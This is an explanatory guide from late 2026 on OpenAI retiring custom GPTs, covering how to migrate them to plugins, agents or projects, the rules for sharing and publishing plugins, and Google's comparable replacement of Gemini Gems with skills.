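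ChatGPT may also fail to use the plugin at all. Someone who opens a refund GPT has already chosen it, but an employee who types "Can she get her money back?" relies on ChatGPT to recognize that the refund skill applies. The skill should therefore state which questions it covers, and staff should know they can call the plugin by name.

An agent is better if support staff want to ask about refunds in a Slack channel and see each other's answers, or if a new refund request should start the work automatically. A GPT that people open every Friday to write the same report could also become an agent, because with a plugin alone they would still have to start the report themselves each week.

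### OpenAI's reasons and other explanations

OpenAI says it recommends plugins because they combine instructions with connected apps, so that a person's guidance "can work alongside the tools and information a task needs". GPTs could also use apps, but not together with custom actions, so plugins have a real advantage. This explains why somebody might prefer a plugin, but not why OpenAI didn't keep GPTs for people who were happy with them.

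*Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* ("Why OpenAI gave up on custom GPTs"; França, 2026) presents the retirement as OpenAI abandoning an idea. OpenAI hasn't described it that way, and the retirement announcement includes no usage figures to show whether GPTs had failed. A thread on OpenAI's forum about access after migration had 112 replies by mid-November, so some people still cared about them.

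More likely, OpenAI wanted one system for extending all its products. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* mentions reports from June that the company was rebuilding ChatGPT as a "super app" that combines agents, coding tools and outside services. The July 9 changes fit those reports. OpenAI put Chat, Work and Codex into one desktop app, moved apps into the Plugin Directory and announced the end of Atlas, its separate browser. Custom GPTs belonged to the chat side of that app, and keeping them would have meant maintaining a second way to package instructions.

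This explanation is still an inference, but it accounts for the timing better than the idea that GPTs had failed, since OpenAI announced the retirement two months after it had a replacement in the same app. It doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped individuals from creating GPTs before telling them about the retirement.

### Later products that do an agent's work

OpenAI introduced workspace agents for long tasks, recurring reports, shared team processes and requests in Slack. Between July and September 2026, it released other products for each of these uses. The new products overlap heavily with workspace agents, though OpenAI didn't present them as replacements.

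**ChatGPT Work** researches a question, uses connected apps and files, and produces a finished document, spreadsheet, presentation or website. The user can follow its progress, change its direction and approve important steps. It can run a task once, repeat it on a schedule or watch for a change.

Unlike workspace agents, Work is available to individuals as well as organizations. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers can use it on the web and phones, and PYMNTS reports that the desktop version is open to every plan. OpenAI also made Work easier for large customers to adopt. Enterprise administrators had to turn on workspace agents, whereas Work turned on automatically after a two-week preview unless an administrator opted out.

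On August 25, OpenAI let scheduled tasks start when something happens in another service. The first supported events were a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel and activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code). In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, an administrator has to allow this. A month later, OpenAI added events from other apps whose plugins support them.

The August release also let people share a scheduled task. Each recipient connects their own apps and gets an independent copy, which they can change. This works well for the sales agent that prepares a brief for each salesperson's meetings, because everyone needs to use their own calendar. It works less well for the Weekly Metrics Reporter, because if ten people have copies and the analyst corrects the percentage-change formula in one, the other nine will still use the old formula.

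**Team tasks** solve that problem for Enterprise customers. On September 29, OpenAI introduced Teams, which are groups of colleagues inside ChatGPT, along with recurring tasks that belong to the group. Authorized members can review the results and edit the task's shared instructions. In OpenAI's example, a task posts a weekly project update to a Slack channel, covering progress, blockers and next steps.

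An administrator sets up the app connections a team may use, and the team's owner turns them on. Members then don't have to connect their own accounts. This is similar to an agent-owned account and carries the same risk, so a service account with narrow access is safer here too.

Enterprise members can send @ChatGPT a direct message in Slack or Microsoft Teams, or mention it in a channel where their organization has enabled it. It uses the company information and tools an administrator has connected to answer questions, summarize discussions and draft work. Workspace agents had been able to work in Slack since April, but OpenAI's instructions for them don't include a way to use them in Microsoft Teams.

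The administrator writes the instructions for @ChatGPT, while each workspace agent has its own builder, procedure and Slack handle. A single assistant is easier to manage and easier for employees to remember. But an agent such as Slate, which handles software requests, follows a procedure that the procurement team wrote and can change. A single set of instructions containing every department's procedures would soon become hard to maintain.

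A dot is an agent that belongs to one person and keeps working between conversations on a cloud computer of its own. Its owner gives it a goal, connects apps and decides what it may do on its own. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing them on September 29 to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Enterprise customers can use them in a beta that is off by default.

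Since October 28, some Pro users in the US have also been able to text with their dot. The dot can text first, for instance when it has an update, and it uses the same memory and plugins as in ChatGPT. Only the owner can text it, so a dot could help the analyst who writes the metrics report but wouldn't work as an assistant for the whole team.

OpenAI did not count dots toward customers' usage allowances for the first month and promised to publish terms for each plan afterward. That month is therefore a poor basis for estimating the cost of a permanent assistant.

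The table compares these products with what workspace agents were introduced to do. The plans listed come from OpenAI's announcements, and availability may have expanded since.

| Function | Later product | Plans | How it differs from a workspace agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a long task across several apps | ChatGPT Work | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu; all plans on desktop | The user starts with a task and doesn't have to build an agent first |
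| Run on a schedule | Scheduled tasks | All, with tighter limits on Free | No separate agent to publish |
| Start when something happens | Event-triggered tasks | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu | Responds to supported apps, not to calls from any software |
| Give colleagues the same routine | Shared scheduled tasks | Free, Go, Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu | Each person gets a separate copy |
| Maintain one process as a team | Team tasks | Enterprise | Belongs to a team, which uses connections an administrator has approved |
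| Answer requests in a channel | @ChatGPT | Enterprise | One general assistant, also in Microsoft Teams |
| Keep working toward a goal | Dots | Pro and Business Premium; Enterprise beta | Serves one person |
| Share a procedure for use in chat | Plugins | All, depending on the plugin | Doesn't start work by itself |

Business customers are the first of two groups that still have a clear reason to use workspace agents. OpenAI limited team tasks and @ChatGPT to Enterprise and didn't mention Business when it introduced shared scheduled tasks. So a small company on the Business plan that wants a shared assistant in Slack would probably still build an agent.

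The second group is companies that want to start work from their own software. An event-triggered task can respond to a new email in Gmail, but a company's order system can't call it directly. Workspace agents have an API trigger that accepts such calls.

### Where workspace agents stand now

OpenAI still offers workspace agents. In late November 2026, its rate card listed a price for agent runs, and its release notes through the end of October mention no retirement, new name or merger with another product.

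But OpenAI has said much less about workspace agents since the summer. Between late April and the end of May, it announced new agent features or controls for Enterprise customers on five dates. The last note that mentions workspace agents is from July 6, when OpenAI began charging for runs. Over the next 16 weeks, it announced Work, event triggers, team tasks and @ChatGPT to the same customers without mentioning workspace agents.

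OpenAI had improved the API trigger by August, so development hasn't stopped entirely, and OpenAI may also be improving agents without announcing it. But if agents were central to its plans, OpenAI would probably have connected at least one of the autumn releases to them. The most likely outcome is that Work and team tasks gradually take over what agents do, although OpenAI hasn't announced any such plan.

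A company with a working agent has no reason to replace it yet. For a new process, an Enterprise customer should try a team task first and build an agent if the process needs its own Slack handle or an API trigger. Writing the procedure as a skill makes sense in either case, because agents and plugins can both use skills. The company would then keep most of its work if OpenAI dropped one of the products.

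### The conversion OpenAI promised

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the tool it promised in April for converting GPTs into workspace agents. Its release notes through late October don't announce one, and its instructions for building agents include no way to import a GPT. The migration that began in September turns GPTs into plugins instead. OpenAI hasn't said whether it canceled the converter or still plans to build it.

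A GPT owner who wants an agent therefore has to set one up by hand, starting with the GPT's instructions and files. Migration might save some of that work, because it turns the instructions into a skill, and a person building an agent can add any skill already available to them. OpenAI doesn't describe this route, so it would be safer to try it with one unimportant GPT first.

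## Moving a custom GPT before retirement

Migrating a custom GPT to a plugin takes only a few clicks. Januschewsky (2026) reviewed OpenAI's retirement FAQ in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* ("Custom GPTs are being shut down") and concluded that the main work is dealing with what the migration leaves behind. For a GPT made of instructions and files, this means testing the plugin and sharing it again. A GPT with a custom action also needs a developer. On December 6, five days before the standard retirement date, the most urgent job is to save a copy of every GPT that somebody might miss.

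### What transfers and what doesn't

Migration copies the last published version of a GPT. The table lists OpenAI's rules, as Januschewsky reports them, and a suggested step for each part.

| Part of the GPT | Does it transfer? | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes, as a skill | Check that ChatGPT uses the skill when it should |
| Knowledge files | Yes, as reference files | Ask one question that only each file can answer |
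| Connected apps | Yes | Test them from a colleague's account |
| Custom actions | No | Replace them or rebuild them through MCP |
| Chosen model | No | Test with the model people will use; Enterprise workspaces apply their own defaults |
| Sharing settings and public link | No; the plugin starts private | Save the list of users and share the plugin again |
| Unpublished edits | No | Publish them before migrating |
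| Name, picture, conversation starters and capability switches | The FAQ doesn't mention them | Take screenshots |

On the retirement date, the GPT's page and all links to it stop working. These links are often in onboarding guides and pinned Slack messages, so the owner should find and replace them.

Past conversations stay in each user's chat history after retirement, but Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) lists them among the things that don't move to the plugin. Anyone who has worked out something useful in a chat with a GPT should copy it into a document that the plugin can use.

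### The steps in order

1. List the GPTs, with the owner, users and last use of each.
2. Save their instructions, files and settings outside ChatGPT.
3. Decide what each GPT should become.
4. Finish any edits and select Update to publish them.
5. Write test questions and record the GPT's answers.
6. Open My GPTs and select "Migrate to plugin".
7. Ask the plugin the same questions and repair what fails.
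8. Share the plugin with the people who used the GPT.
9. Tell them where to find it, what has changed and when the old link stops working.

Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications teams, recommends a similar order and suggests converting the most important GPT first. This makes sense so close to the deadline because it leaves the most time to fix that GPT. The guide also suggests asking the IT department whether skills are switched on, who can upload and share them, and how to distribute a skill to the whole team.

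In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the GPTs section of the analytics shows how much people use each GPT. OpenAI marks a GPT as unassigned if its owner has left the organization. These GPTs need a separate check, since their users may have nobody to ask about the move.

An owner can save a GPT by pasting its instructions into a document and collecting the original files. If the GPT has a custom action, the owner should also copy the description of its API requests and note who manages the login. Januschewsky found nothing in the FAQ about what happens to the contents of a GPT that nobody migrates, and no mention of an export or a retrieval period.

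Step 4 is easy to miss. ChatGPT saves edits to an existing GPT as a draft until somebody selects Update, and migration ignores drafts. Publishing an update doesn't make a private GPT public. After migration, the original GPT stays usable until retirement but becomes read-only, so later corrections have to go into the plugin and won't reach colleagues who keep using the old GPT.

### Who can migrate a GPT, and from which account

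In a managed workspace, a GPT's creator or a workspace admin can migrate it once the workspace has the migration feature. For bulk migration, OpenAI currently lets only a workspace Owner retrieve the full inventory of GPTs. OpenAI doesn't list colleagues with editing rights among those who can migrate a GPT, so they can ask its creator or an admin to do it. People who only use someone else's GPT can't migrate it.

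The migration has to start in the account or workspace where the GPT was created. Cal Poly, a California university, tells its ChatGPT users that GPTs can't be exported or transferred to another owner and must be recreated by hand. An employee who built a work GPT in a personal account can therefore migrate it there or rebuild it in the company's workspace.

Merging a personal workspace into a Business one is an exception because it moves the GPTs too. But OpenAI deletes the personal workspace's plugins during the merge, and nobody can undo it. Someone who plans to merge should either merge before migrating or keep copies of everything in the plugins and merge later.

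The migration option may also be missing, because OpenAI enables it for different accounts at different times. *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems* (Komando, 2026) recommends a project as a substitute. A project is a folder in ChatGPT with its own chats, files and instructions. The owner selects "New project", pastes the GPT's instructions into the project settings and uploads its files, which takes a few minutes.

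### Choosing what each GPT should become

If a GPT has had no users for three months and its owner can't name anyone who needs it, the company can save its instructions and delete it instead of migrating it. Migrating it would add a skill that ChatGPT could choose by mistake. Before deleting it, the owner should check for seasonal work, since a GPT for the annual report may be idle from March to December. If the GPT's files are confidential, deleting it is better than letting it expire, because it is unclear what OpenAI does with them after retirement.

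A plugin suits guidance that people use while they work in chat, such as a style guide, a refund policy or a method for reviewing contracts. The person has a question and can judge the answer. Migrating the GPT also creates most of the plugin.

But a skill doesn't run on every message, as *Custom GPTs are retiring* (Stainton, 2026) points out. If a rule has to apply throughout a conversation, a project may be safer, because its instructions cover every chat inside it. A project also suits a GPT that only one person uses.

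Work that should run by itself, such as a Friday report, needs a workspace agent or, for Enterprise customers, a team task. Migrating the GPT first is still useful, because the team can keep producing the report by hand while it builds and tests the agent.

People outside the company usually need an application built on OpenAI's API, which lets customers ask questions on the company's own site without a ChatGPT account. OpenAI didn't design GPTs to be embedded in websites, and users must sign in to ChatGPT to chat with one. If all the users have ChatGPT accounts, a public plugin may be enough.

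An application also costs the most to maintain. The company pays for the questions its customers ask and has to update the software when OpenAI retires a model it uses. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, generally available models get at least six months' notice, and specialized variants get at least three. If the company won't have a developer to act on those notices, it shouldn't build the application.

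### Replacing a custom action

In a plugin, an MCP server replaces a custom action. It is a program that gives ChatGPT named tools, such as "check stock", and passes each request to the outside API. The company's own system can usually stay as it is, but Digital Matters warns that a developer has to build the server.

Before hiring a developer, the owner should check whether the connection is still necessary. If the service now has a ready-made app, the plugin can use that. If the action only looked up a list that changes twice a year, a reference file is enough. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* advises developers to start with the smallest plugin that covers the task, and they can add an optional MCP server later.

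If the connection is necessary, the developer writes one tool for each request the GPT used to make. Separate tools should read and change data, because a read-only tool is easier to approve. The developer then hosts the server where ChatGPT can reach it and sets up a login.

A server that only colleagues will use doesn't need OpenAI's public review. OpenAI's *Prepare remote MCP capabilities for plugin submission* tells companies to submit a plugin only if they want it publicly available, and otherwise to use a custom MCP connection. The company is then responsible for checking that the server is safe.

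To test the connection, a user installs the resulting plugin, starts a new conversation, types @ and selects the plugin. They should try every tool, including any that change data, and check when ChatGPT asks for confirmation. A workspace agent has its own approval settings, so a tool that requires confirmation in chat may run without it in an agent.

### One GPT from start to finish

Suppose a bicycle parts wholesaler has an Enterprise workspace where 30 salespeople use a GPT called Parts Desk. The company, test results and hours in this example are invented.

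Parts Desk has 1,200 words of instructions and five files: a price list, a compatibility chart, the returns policy, the delivery terms and a guide to writing customer emails. Its custom action, getStock, takes a part number and a warehouse and returns the number of units available. The instructions require the GPT to call getStock before it promises a delivery.

On Monday, December 7, the sales manager who owns the GPT saves its contents and the list of users, then asks the GPT ten questions and records the answers. For stock questions, the manager compares each answer with the database at that moment, because the quantity will be different by the next test.

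The manager migrates the GPT, which turns its instructions into a skill and its five files into reference files. The skill still contains the sentence about getStock, even though getStock no longer exists. The manager repeats the test, then replaces that sentence with "Stock checks are not available yet. Send the user to the stock screen, and never estimate a quantity or promise a delivery."

A developer builds an MCP server with a single tool:

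> **check_stock**
> Input: part number and warehouse
> Result: units available and the time of the last update
> Access: read only

An administrator reviews the server and connects it to the workspace. The manager adds the connection to the plugin and changes the skill again so that it calls check_stock and sends users to the stock screen only if the tool fails. This work finishes on December 16, five days after the old GPT is retired, so the manager needs the saved answers for the final comparison.

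| Question | Old GPT | Plugin just after migration | Plugin after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chain fits a 12-speed Alto cassette? | Right | Right | Right |
| How many AL-204 chains are in Leeds? | Right | Wrong: can't check | Right |
| Can we deliver 40 of them tomorrow? The part is AL-204, from Leeds. | Right | Wrong: promises delivery without checking stock | Right |
| Can a shop return opened brake fluid? | Right | Right | Right |
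| Write an email refusing a return after 45 days. | Right | Wrong: leaves out the return number | Right |
| What discount applies to 200 tires? | Right | Right | Right |
| Will this one fit? | Right: asks which part and bike | Wrong: gives general advice | Wrong unless the user names the plugin |
| Is part AL-999 in stock in Leeds? (No such part exists.) | Right | Wrong: can't check | Right |
| What do 12 AL-204 chains and 30 inner tubes cost? | Right | Right | Right |
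| Write a birthday message for a colleague. | Wrong: uses the customer email format | Right | Right |
| **Total right** | **9** | **5** | **9** |

The delivery promise is the most serious error because a salesperson could repeat it to a customer, so the manager corrects it first, on the day of the migration. The return number was missing from the email because the tester's custom instructions asked for short emails, so the manager edits the skill to require the number.

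The old GPT and the repaired plugin have the same score but fail on different questions. In an ordinary chat, the question "Will this one fit?" doesn't show that "this one" is a bicycle part. A skill description broad enough to cover that question might also trigger the skill in conversations about clothes or furniture, so the manager tells staff to type @ and choose Parts Desk.

Komando recommends rewriting the old instructions during the move, starting with a sentence on exactly when to use them and keeping only the rules specific to the job. This is good advice for a skill, but the manager should test the migrated version before rewriting it. Otherwise, if an answer gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the migration or the rewrite caused it.

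A ten-question test can reveal a missing connection, but it's too small to show whether the plugin is wrong 3% or 10% of the time. For the first two weeks, the manager should collect the questions the plugin gets wrong and add them to the test.

The manager shares the plugin on Wednesday, December 9, with this message:

> Parts Desk is now a plugin. Start a new chat, type @ and choose Parts Desk. The old link stops working on Friday, but your past conversations stay in your history. Until December 16, please check quantities on the stock screen. After that, ChatGPT will ask you to sign in the first time you check stock. If an answer looks wrong, send me the question.

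The whole move takes 20 hours. The developer spends 12 hours on the server, and the administrator spends 2 reviewing and connecting it. The manager spends the other 6 saving the GPT, testing it, revising the skill and informing the team. Without the custom action, the company would avoid at least the 14 hours of technical work.

### Sorting 40 GPTs

A company with many GPTs should sort them before it migrates any. The hours in this example are estimates. The 12 hours for an agent match the setup time assumed earlier for the Weekly Metrics Reporter.

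| Kind of GPT | Number | Replacement | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 14 | None; save a copy and delete | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Nearly the same as another GPT | 5 | Merge into the better one | 1 | 5 |
| Instructions and files, used in chat | 12 | Plugin | 1.5 | 18 |
| Also uses connected apps | 3 | Plugin | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Used by one person for one subject | 1 | Project | 0.5 | 0.5 |
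| Has a custom action | 2 | Plugin with an MCP server | 20 | 40 |
| Writes a weekly report | 2 | Workspace agent or team task | 12 | 24 |
| Answers customers' questions | 1 | Application on the API | 80 | 80 |
| **Total** | **40** | | | **178.5** |

Five GPTs account for 144 of the hours, or about four fifths. The other 35 need 34.5 hours, which two people could finish between Monday and Thursday if they put other work aside. Migrating the 14 unused GPTs, at an hour and a half each, would add 17.5 hours for no benefit.

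The owner of a duplicate should copy its useful instructions into the better GPT and publish the update before anyone migrates that GPT. Three typical requests are enough for a first test of the simple plugins. A GPT that gives legal or financial guidance should be tested with more.

The five difficult GPTs need a temporary arrangement. The company can migrate the two with custom actions and tell people to look up the missing data themselves, as at the bicycle wholesaler. It can turn the two report writers into plugins that somebody starts by hand each week. Customers will lose their assistant on December 11, so the company should direct them to its help page or support staff in the meantime. Building the application would take nearly half of all the hours, so the company should first find out how many customers used the GPT.

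### Common failures and how they show

Many faults in a migrated plugin still produce a fluent answer. The table starts with what a user would notice.

| What people notice | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin follows a rule the owner has already changed | The change was still a draft at migration | Correct the skill, since the old GPT is read-only |
| An answer is sensible but ignores the company's rules | ChatGPT didn't use the skill | Name the plugin with @; if that works, improve the skill's description |
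| An answer contradicts a reference file | ChatGPT didn't read the file or read the wrong one | Name the file in the skill and require a quotation from it |
| ChatGPT gives a current figure without looking it up | The custom action is missing | Forbid estimates until a new connection works |
| ChatGPT explains a calculation but doesn't run the plugin's script | Standard chat can't run scripts that come with a plugin | Put the method in the skill or use a tool on an MCP server |
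| The owner can use the plugin but colleagues can't find it | It is still private, or their role doesn't allow it | Share it and check their permissions |
| Colleagues can open the plugin but get no data | They lack access to a connected app | Test with an ordinary user's account |

Januschewsky notes that the limit on scripts also applies in Instant mode, although standard chat can read a plugin's reference files. A GPT that relied on an uploaded program may therefore look complete after migration but give worse calculations.

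Some problems may be faults in OpenAI's products. In November 2026, users on OpenAI's forum reported that ChatGPT never finished scanning an MCP server for tools. If a new tool doesn't appear in the plugin, the developer should check the server's logs first. If they show no request from ChatGPT, rewriting the tool won't help and the company needs help from OpenAI.

Others reported that some apps that worked in ChatGPT were missing from workspace agents. An Enterprise user complained that a migrated plugin had no guaranteed way to make files available when it ran. A team turning a GPT into an agent should confirm that the agent has the apps it needs before writing the instructions.

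Another user found no way to delete a skill or file in Plugin Creator, OpenAI's tool for building plugins, and warned that this makes mistakes hard to reverse. It is therefore safer to test large changes in a separate plugin, and to remove confidential or outdated files from the GPT before migrating it.

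## What happens to public GPTs and the people who made them

A company that moves a GPT can message the people who use it, but the maker of a public GPT usually can't, because builders don't see users' conversations and anyone can share a public link. When the GPT is retired, those users lose it unless the maker publishes a replacement and they find it.

### What strangers lose

A GPT's retirement date depends on the workspace where its maker created it, but users can't easily tell which workspace that was. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists details that a GPT's public page can show, including its name, description, category, ratings and builder profile, but none of these identifies the maker's plan. OpenAI advises users to look for a notice on the GPT and for guidance from its maker.

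OpenAI also warns that access to a public GPT doesn't guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it. The maker may never build one, or may share it only with colleagues. Even a public plugin may be unavailable in the user's country, and an employer or school can disable it.

Users can't keep a copy of a public GPT. Public sharing lets them chat with it but not view its settings, so they can save useful answers but not the instructions behind them. The old link won't take them to the plugin.

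The best place for a notice is therefore the GPT itself. If the maker's subscription still allows editing, they can add the replacement's name or a website address to the GPT's description and select Update. They have to do this before migrating the GPT, because migration makes the original read-only.

### Sharing from a personal account

Consider again the tutor with a popular GPT and a Plus subscription. The tutor can't create or publish another GPT but can edit the existing one until it retires. They can also build a plugin, either by migrating the GPT, if their account has that option, or with Plugin Creator. Getting the plugin to students is harder:

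| Who should have access | Custom GPT | Plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Only the maker | Invite-only | Private, the default for new workspace plugins |
| Colleagues | Invitation, workspace link or whole workspace | Invitation, workspace link or workspace directory |
| Anyone who has the link | Public link, without a store listing | No equivalent in OpenAI's instructions |
| Everyone | GPT Store | Public directory, after review |

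The third row matters most to the tutor, who could previously send a link to 60 students without publicizing the GPT. For plugins, OpenAI describes link sharing only within a workspace. The directory has a Personal page for plugins that a user created or that others shared with them, but OpenAI doesn't explain how to share a plugin between personal accounts.

The tutor can publish the plugin to everyone or give students the instructions to paste into their own projects. Students who paste the instructions won't get later corrections unless they copy them in by hand.

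### The conditions for a public plugin

Makers publish plugins through OpenAI's developer platform, which is separate from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* doesn't make a particular ChatGPT subscription a condition. It sets out these steps:

1. Verify an individual or business identity. The directory shows the name attached to it.
2. Upload the plugin as a ZIP file.
3. Correct the problems that automated checks find in its listing or skills.
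4. Submit it to OpenAI's review team.
5. Publish it after approval.

A plugin with an MCP server needs more preparation. The maker supplies a video and eight test cases. The plugin should handle five of these, and in the other three it should refuse, ask for clarification or fall back safely. If the service requires a login, reviewers also need a test account that works without a code sent by email or text message.

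OpenAI doesn't currently accept public submissions whose package refers to connected apps, so a GPT that used the Google Drive app can't go straight from migration to the public directory. The submission form also can't connect a server that requires an API key. A maker whose custom action used an API key may have to add OAuth, which lets users sign in to the outside service and approve access.

OpenAI generally advises makers to start with a small plugin and add a server later, but they can't currently add an MCP server to an existing skills-only plugin through the submission portal. If the tutor expects to need a live connection soon, the first upload should include the server.

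OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a privacy policy, a support contact and content suitable for users aged 13 to 17. A plugin also has to do something that ChatGPT and Codex don't already do. This could exclude many GPTs that are little more than a saved prompt, such as one that writes polite emails. A GPT built around a tutor's own collection of chemistry problems has a better case.

The guidelines also state that skills-only plugins "may be subject to additional eligibility requirements" but don't list them. This uncertainty affects ordinary makers most, because migrating a GPT made of instructions and files produces a skills-only plugin. The tutor could meet every published condition and still not get a listing.

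### The store and the money

OpenAI counted 3 million GPTs in January 2024, but that figure doesn't separate public GPTs from private ones. PYMNTS reported at the time that OpenAI claimed 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's current help pages on GPTs give no newer count, so the size of the loss in December 2026 is unknown.

OpenAI's publishing guide doesn't give a separate closing date for the GPT Store. After the standard retirement takes effect, the store can offer only GPTs from workspaces with a later retirement date, and eventually none.

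When the store opened, OpenAI promised to start sharing revenue with builders in the United States in the first quarter of 2024, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI's current guide explains how to choose a store category, complete a builder profile and appeal a rejection, but it doesn't mention payments. The plugin guidelines don't offer makers a share of revenue either, so the old promise may not carry over.

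Makers had other ideas for earning money. In a list of OpenAI forum discussions that includes *Exploring Ways to Monetize Free ChatGPT Plugins*, a thread asking how GPT builders make money had more than 12,000 views, and another about putting a premium GPT behind a paywall had 24 replies. These threads show that people wanted to charge for GPTs, but they don't show whether many succeeded.

OpenAI allows plugins to sell only physical goods. A bicycle shop's plugin, for example, can show a chain and send the buyer to the shop's own website to pay. Plugins can't sell subscriptions, digital content or credits, and they can't show advertisements or link directly to a checkout page for an upgrade.

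However, customers may sign in to an account they already pay for and use its features. A hiking service could therefore still serve its paying members through a plugin. It could tell them that a feature needs a different plan and link to a page describing the plans, but it would have to make the sale elsewhere.

This is much worse for a tutor who wants to charge $5 a month for a set of instructions. The tutor would need a website, a payment system and a way to check who has paid, probably through an MCP server. It may be simpler to build a separate application, set the price and sell access directly.

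### What makers object to

The busiest thread about the migration on OpenAI's developer forum is about access. It grew from 44 replies in mid-October to 112 a month later, when it had more than 4,300 views. Most other recent threads about plugins had fewer than 250 views. Forum users are not a representative sample of GPT makers, but access drew more attention there than any single technical fault.

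The sharing rules explain why. Free users could chat with any public GPT, but whether they can install a plugin depends on their plan, their region and what the plugin contains. In October, a user asked how to share a private skill with personal accounts so that it updates automatically and people don't have to use GitHub or type commands. Nobody had replied by the middle of the month.

Other complaints came from people who had tried to follow OpenAI's process:

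- Some had verified their identity or organization, but the plugin portal still asked for verification or blocked them from creating a plugin.
- Others had a plugin rejected and then couldn't upload a corrected version.
- One maker of a biomedical reference tool objected that reviewers had rejected it for accepting medications and named conditions as input, although similar plugins were already in the directory.
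- Another described a month of migration work that ended in a dead end.
- The maker of a published plugin couldn't update its login system after changing providers, and reported going around in circles with support.

The biomedical case may depend on how reviewers interpret OpenAI's ban on plugins collecting protected health information, which generally means medical information tied to an identifiable person. Someone who looks up a drug in a reference work isn't necessarily disclosing their own condition. But a reviewer can't tell from an input field called "medication" whether people will use it for research or enter their own prescriptions, so the maker would need to show how the tool separates the two uses.

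Under OpenAI's submission guide, makers of rejected plugins can fix the package and upload it again, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. The forum complaints suggest that the portal didn't always allow the new upload. The guide gives no time limit for a review, so a plugin submitted on December 6 may not be public by December 11.

Some makers also objected to losing control. OpenAI's case for combining guidance with the user's other tools is persuasive for a citation checker that people use while writing an essay. It is less persuasive for a tutor that must never give away the answer, since the same chat may include an instruction to give it.

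One plugin listing covers both ChatGPT and Codex, and ChatGPT can suggest a plugin during a conversation, so people may come across it without searching a store. OpenAI says useful and popular plugins may qualify for better placement. Changes to the tools on a maker's server can go live after automated checks, without a new upload, but changes to a skill require one. The tutor, who used to correct a GPT by selecting Update, will now have to upload a new ZIP file and complete whatever review applies.

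These benefits help makers who pass review and want a large audience. They don't resolve the complaint about access, since the tutor with 60 students only wanted a link.

Some GPT makers have already seen OpenAI replace a product they built on. OpenAI phased out its first plugins, released in 2023, in favor of GPTs, and Gizmodo reported that developers were angry. That year OpenAI also added PDF analysis to ChatGPT, which made many developers' products useless. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the advice "don't build a thin wrapper on top of OpenAI". OpenAI then made thin wrappers very easy to build with custom GPTs and invited everyone to publish them.

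### Classes that relied on a link

The retirement date is a particular problem for teachers because it falls in the middle of the school year. THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported the retirement to readers in school technology on October 5. A teacher who first learned of it there had less than ten weeks to replace a tool that students might already be using.

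A teacher could share a GPT by putting one link in an assignment. If the tool becomes a public plugin, each student has to find and install it, then remember to call it by name if ChatGPT doesn't select it. If the school manages the students' accounts, an administrator may have to allow the plugin first. OpenAI also doesn't let public plugins explicitly target children under 13, so a reading helper for ten-year-olds isn't eligible.

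A school with its own workspace may be able to avoid the public directory by sharing the plugin internally. OpenAI mentions Business and Enterprise, but not Edu, in its sentence about members sharing plugins with each other, so a school should test sharing with one student account before a teacher rewrites any assignments.

Schools that use Google Classroom face a similar change. Google is replacing Gems, which are customized versions of its Gemini assistant much like custom GPTs, with skills, which won't be available in Classroom. *What happens to the Gemini Gems you assigned in Google Classroom* (Downes, 2026) discusses an article by Flint, an education company, about teachers who assigned Gems to their students. Flint promotes its own product as an alternative. Downes doesn't vouch for it, but he warns more broadly about the danger of relying on a proprietary platform.

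### How Google is retiring Gems

The March 2027 date often given for the end of Gems applies only to business and enterprise customers. Personal accounts lose them much sooner, according to *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* (Siddiqui, 2026). The dates below for organizations come from Comms With AI, which checked them against Google's pages on December 4.

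| | Custom GPTs | Gems |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | December 11, 2026, unless a notice gives another date | Read-only since November 17; removed on December 17, 2026 |
| Business and enterprise | December 11, 2026, or later for approved exceptions | No sooner than March 1, 2027 |
| Education | December 11, 2026, unless a notice gives another date | No sooner than June 1, 2027 |
| Replacement | Plugins | Skills |
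| Conversion | A creator or administrator starts it | Automatic, into draft skills |

Google has given organizations more time than OpenAI has. A school that manages its Gemini accounts can keep its Gems until at least June, when many school years are over or nearly so. The two companies gave individuals similar notice. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* that Google had begun warning Gem users by the end of September.

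Google planned to start bringing skills to Workspace, its paid service for organizations, on October 5 and finish by mid-November. Mehta (2026), in *Gemini Skills rollout has hit a speed bump for some users*, reported on October 14 that the company had paused the rollout to make sure access was "safe and reliable", and had no new date. The later deadline for organizations helps only if they get skills well before it.

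Google addressed two of the biggest gaps on the day it froze personal Gems. Siddiqui reports that users can now attach files of up to 100 MB to a skill and share it on the web with permission to view or edit. That is close to what OpenAI's personal users are missing. Li (2026) notes in *Google details Gems to skills migration, including free access* that Google also offers skills without a subscription.

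But the automatic conversion loses some features too. Skills don't support Deep Research, Gemini's tool for long research reports, or Guided Learning, its tutoring mode. They also don't accept audio, video, compressed archives or old Microsoft Office formats, so a language teacher whose Gem relied on recordings would need another way to supply them.

Microsoft had already removed the GPT builder from the consumer version of its Copilot assistant in July 2024. Comms With AI found no current plans to retire similar tools in Copilot or in Anthropic's Claude, and reports that both now accept skill files.

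### Taking the instructions elsewhere

A maker who is tired of moving can at least make the next move easier. Google and Microsoft both base their skills on SKILL.md, a text file that holds instructions, and OpenAI's plugins use files of the same name. The file starts with a name and a description, which tells the assistant when the skill applies. The tutor's might look like this (an illustration):

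> **name:** chemistry-tutor
>
> **description:** Use when a student asks for help with a school chemistry problem.
>
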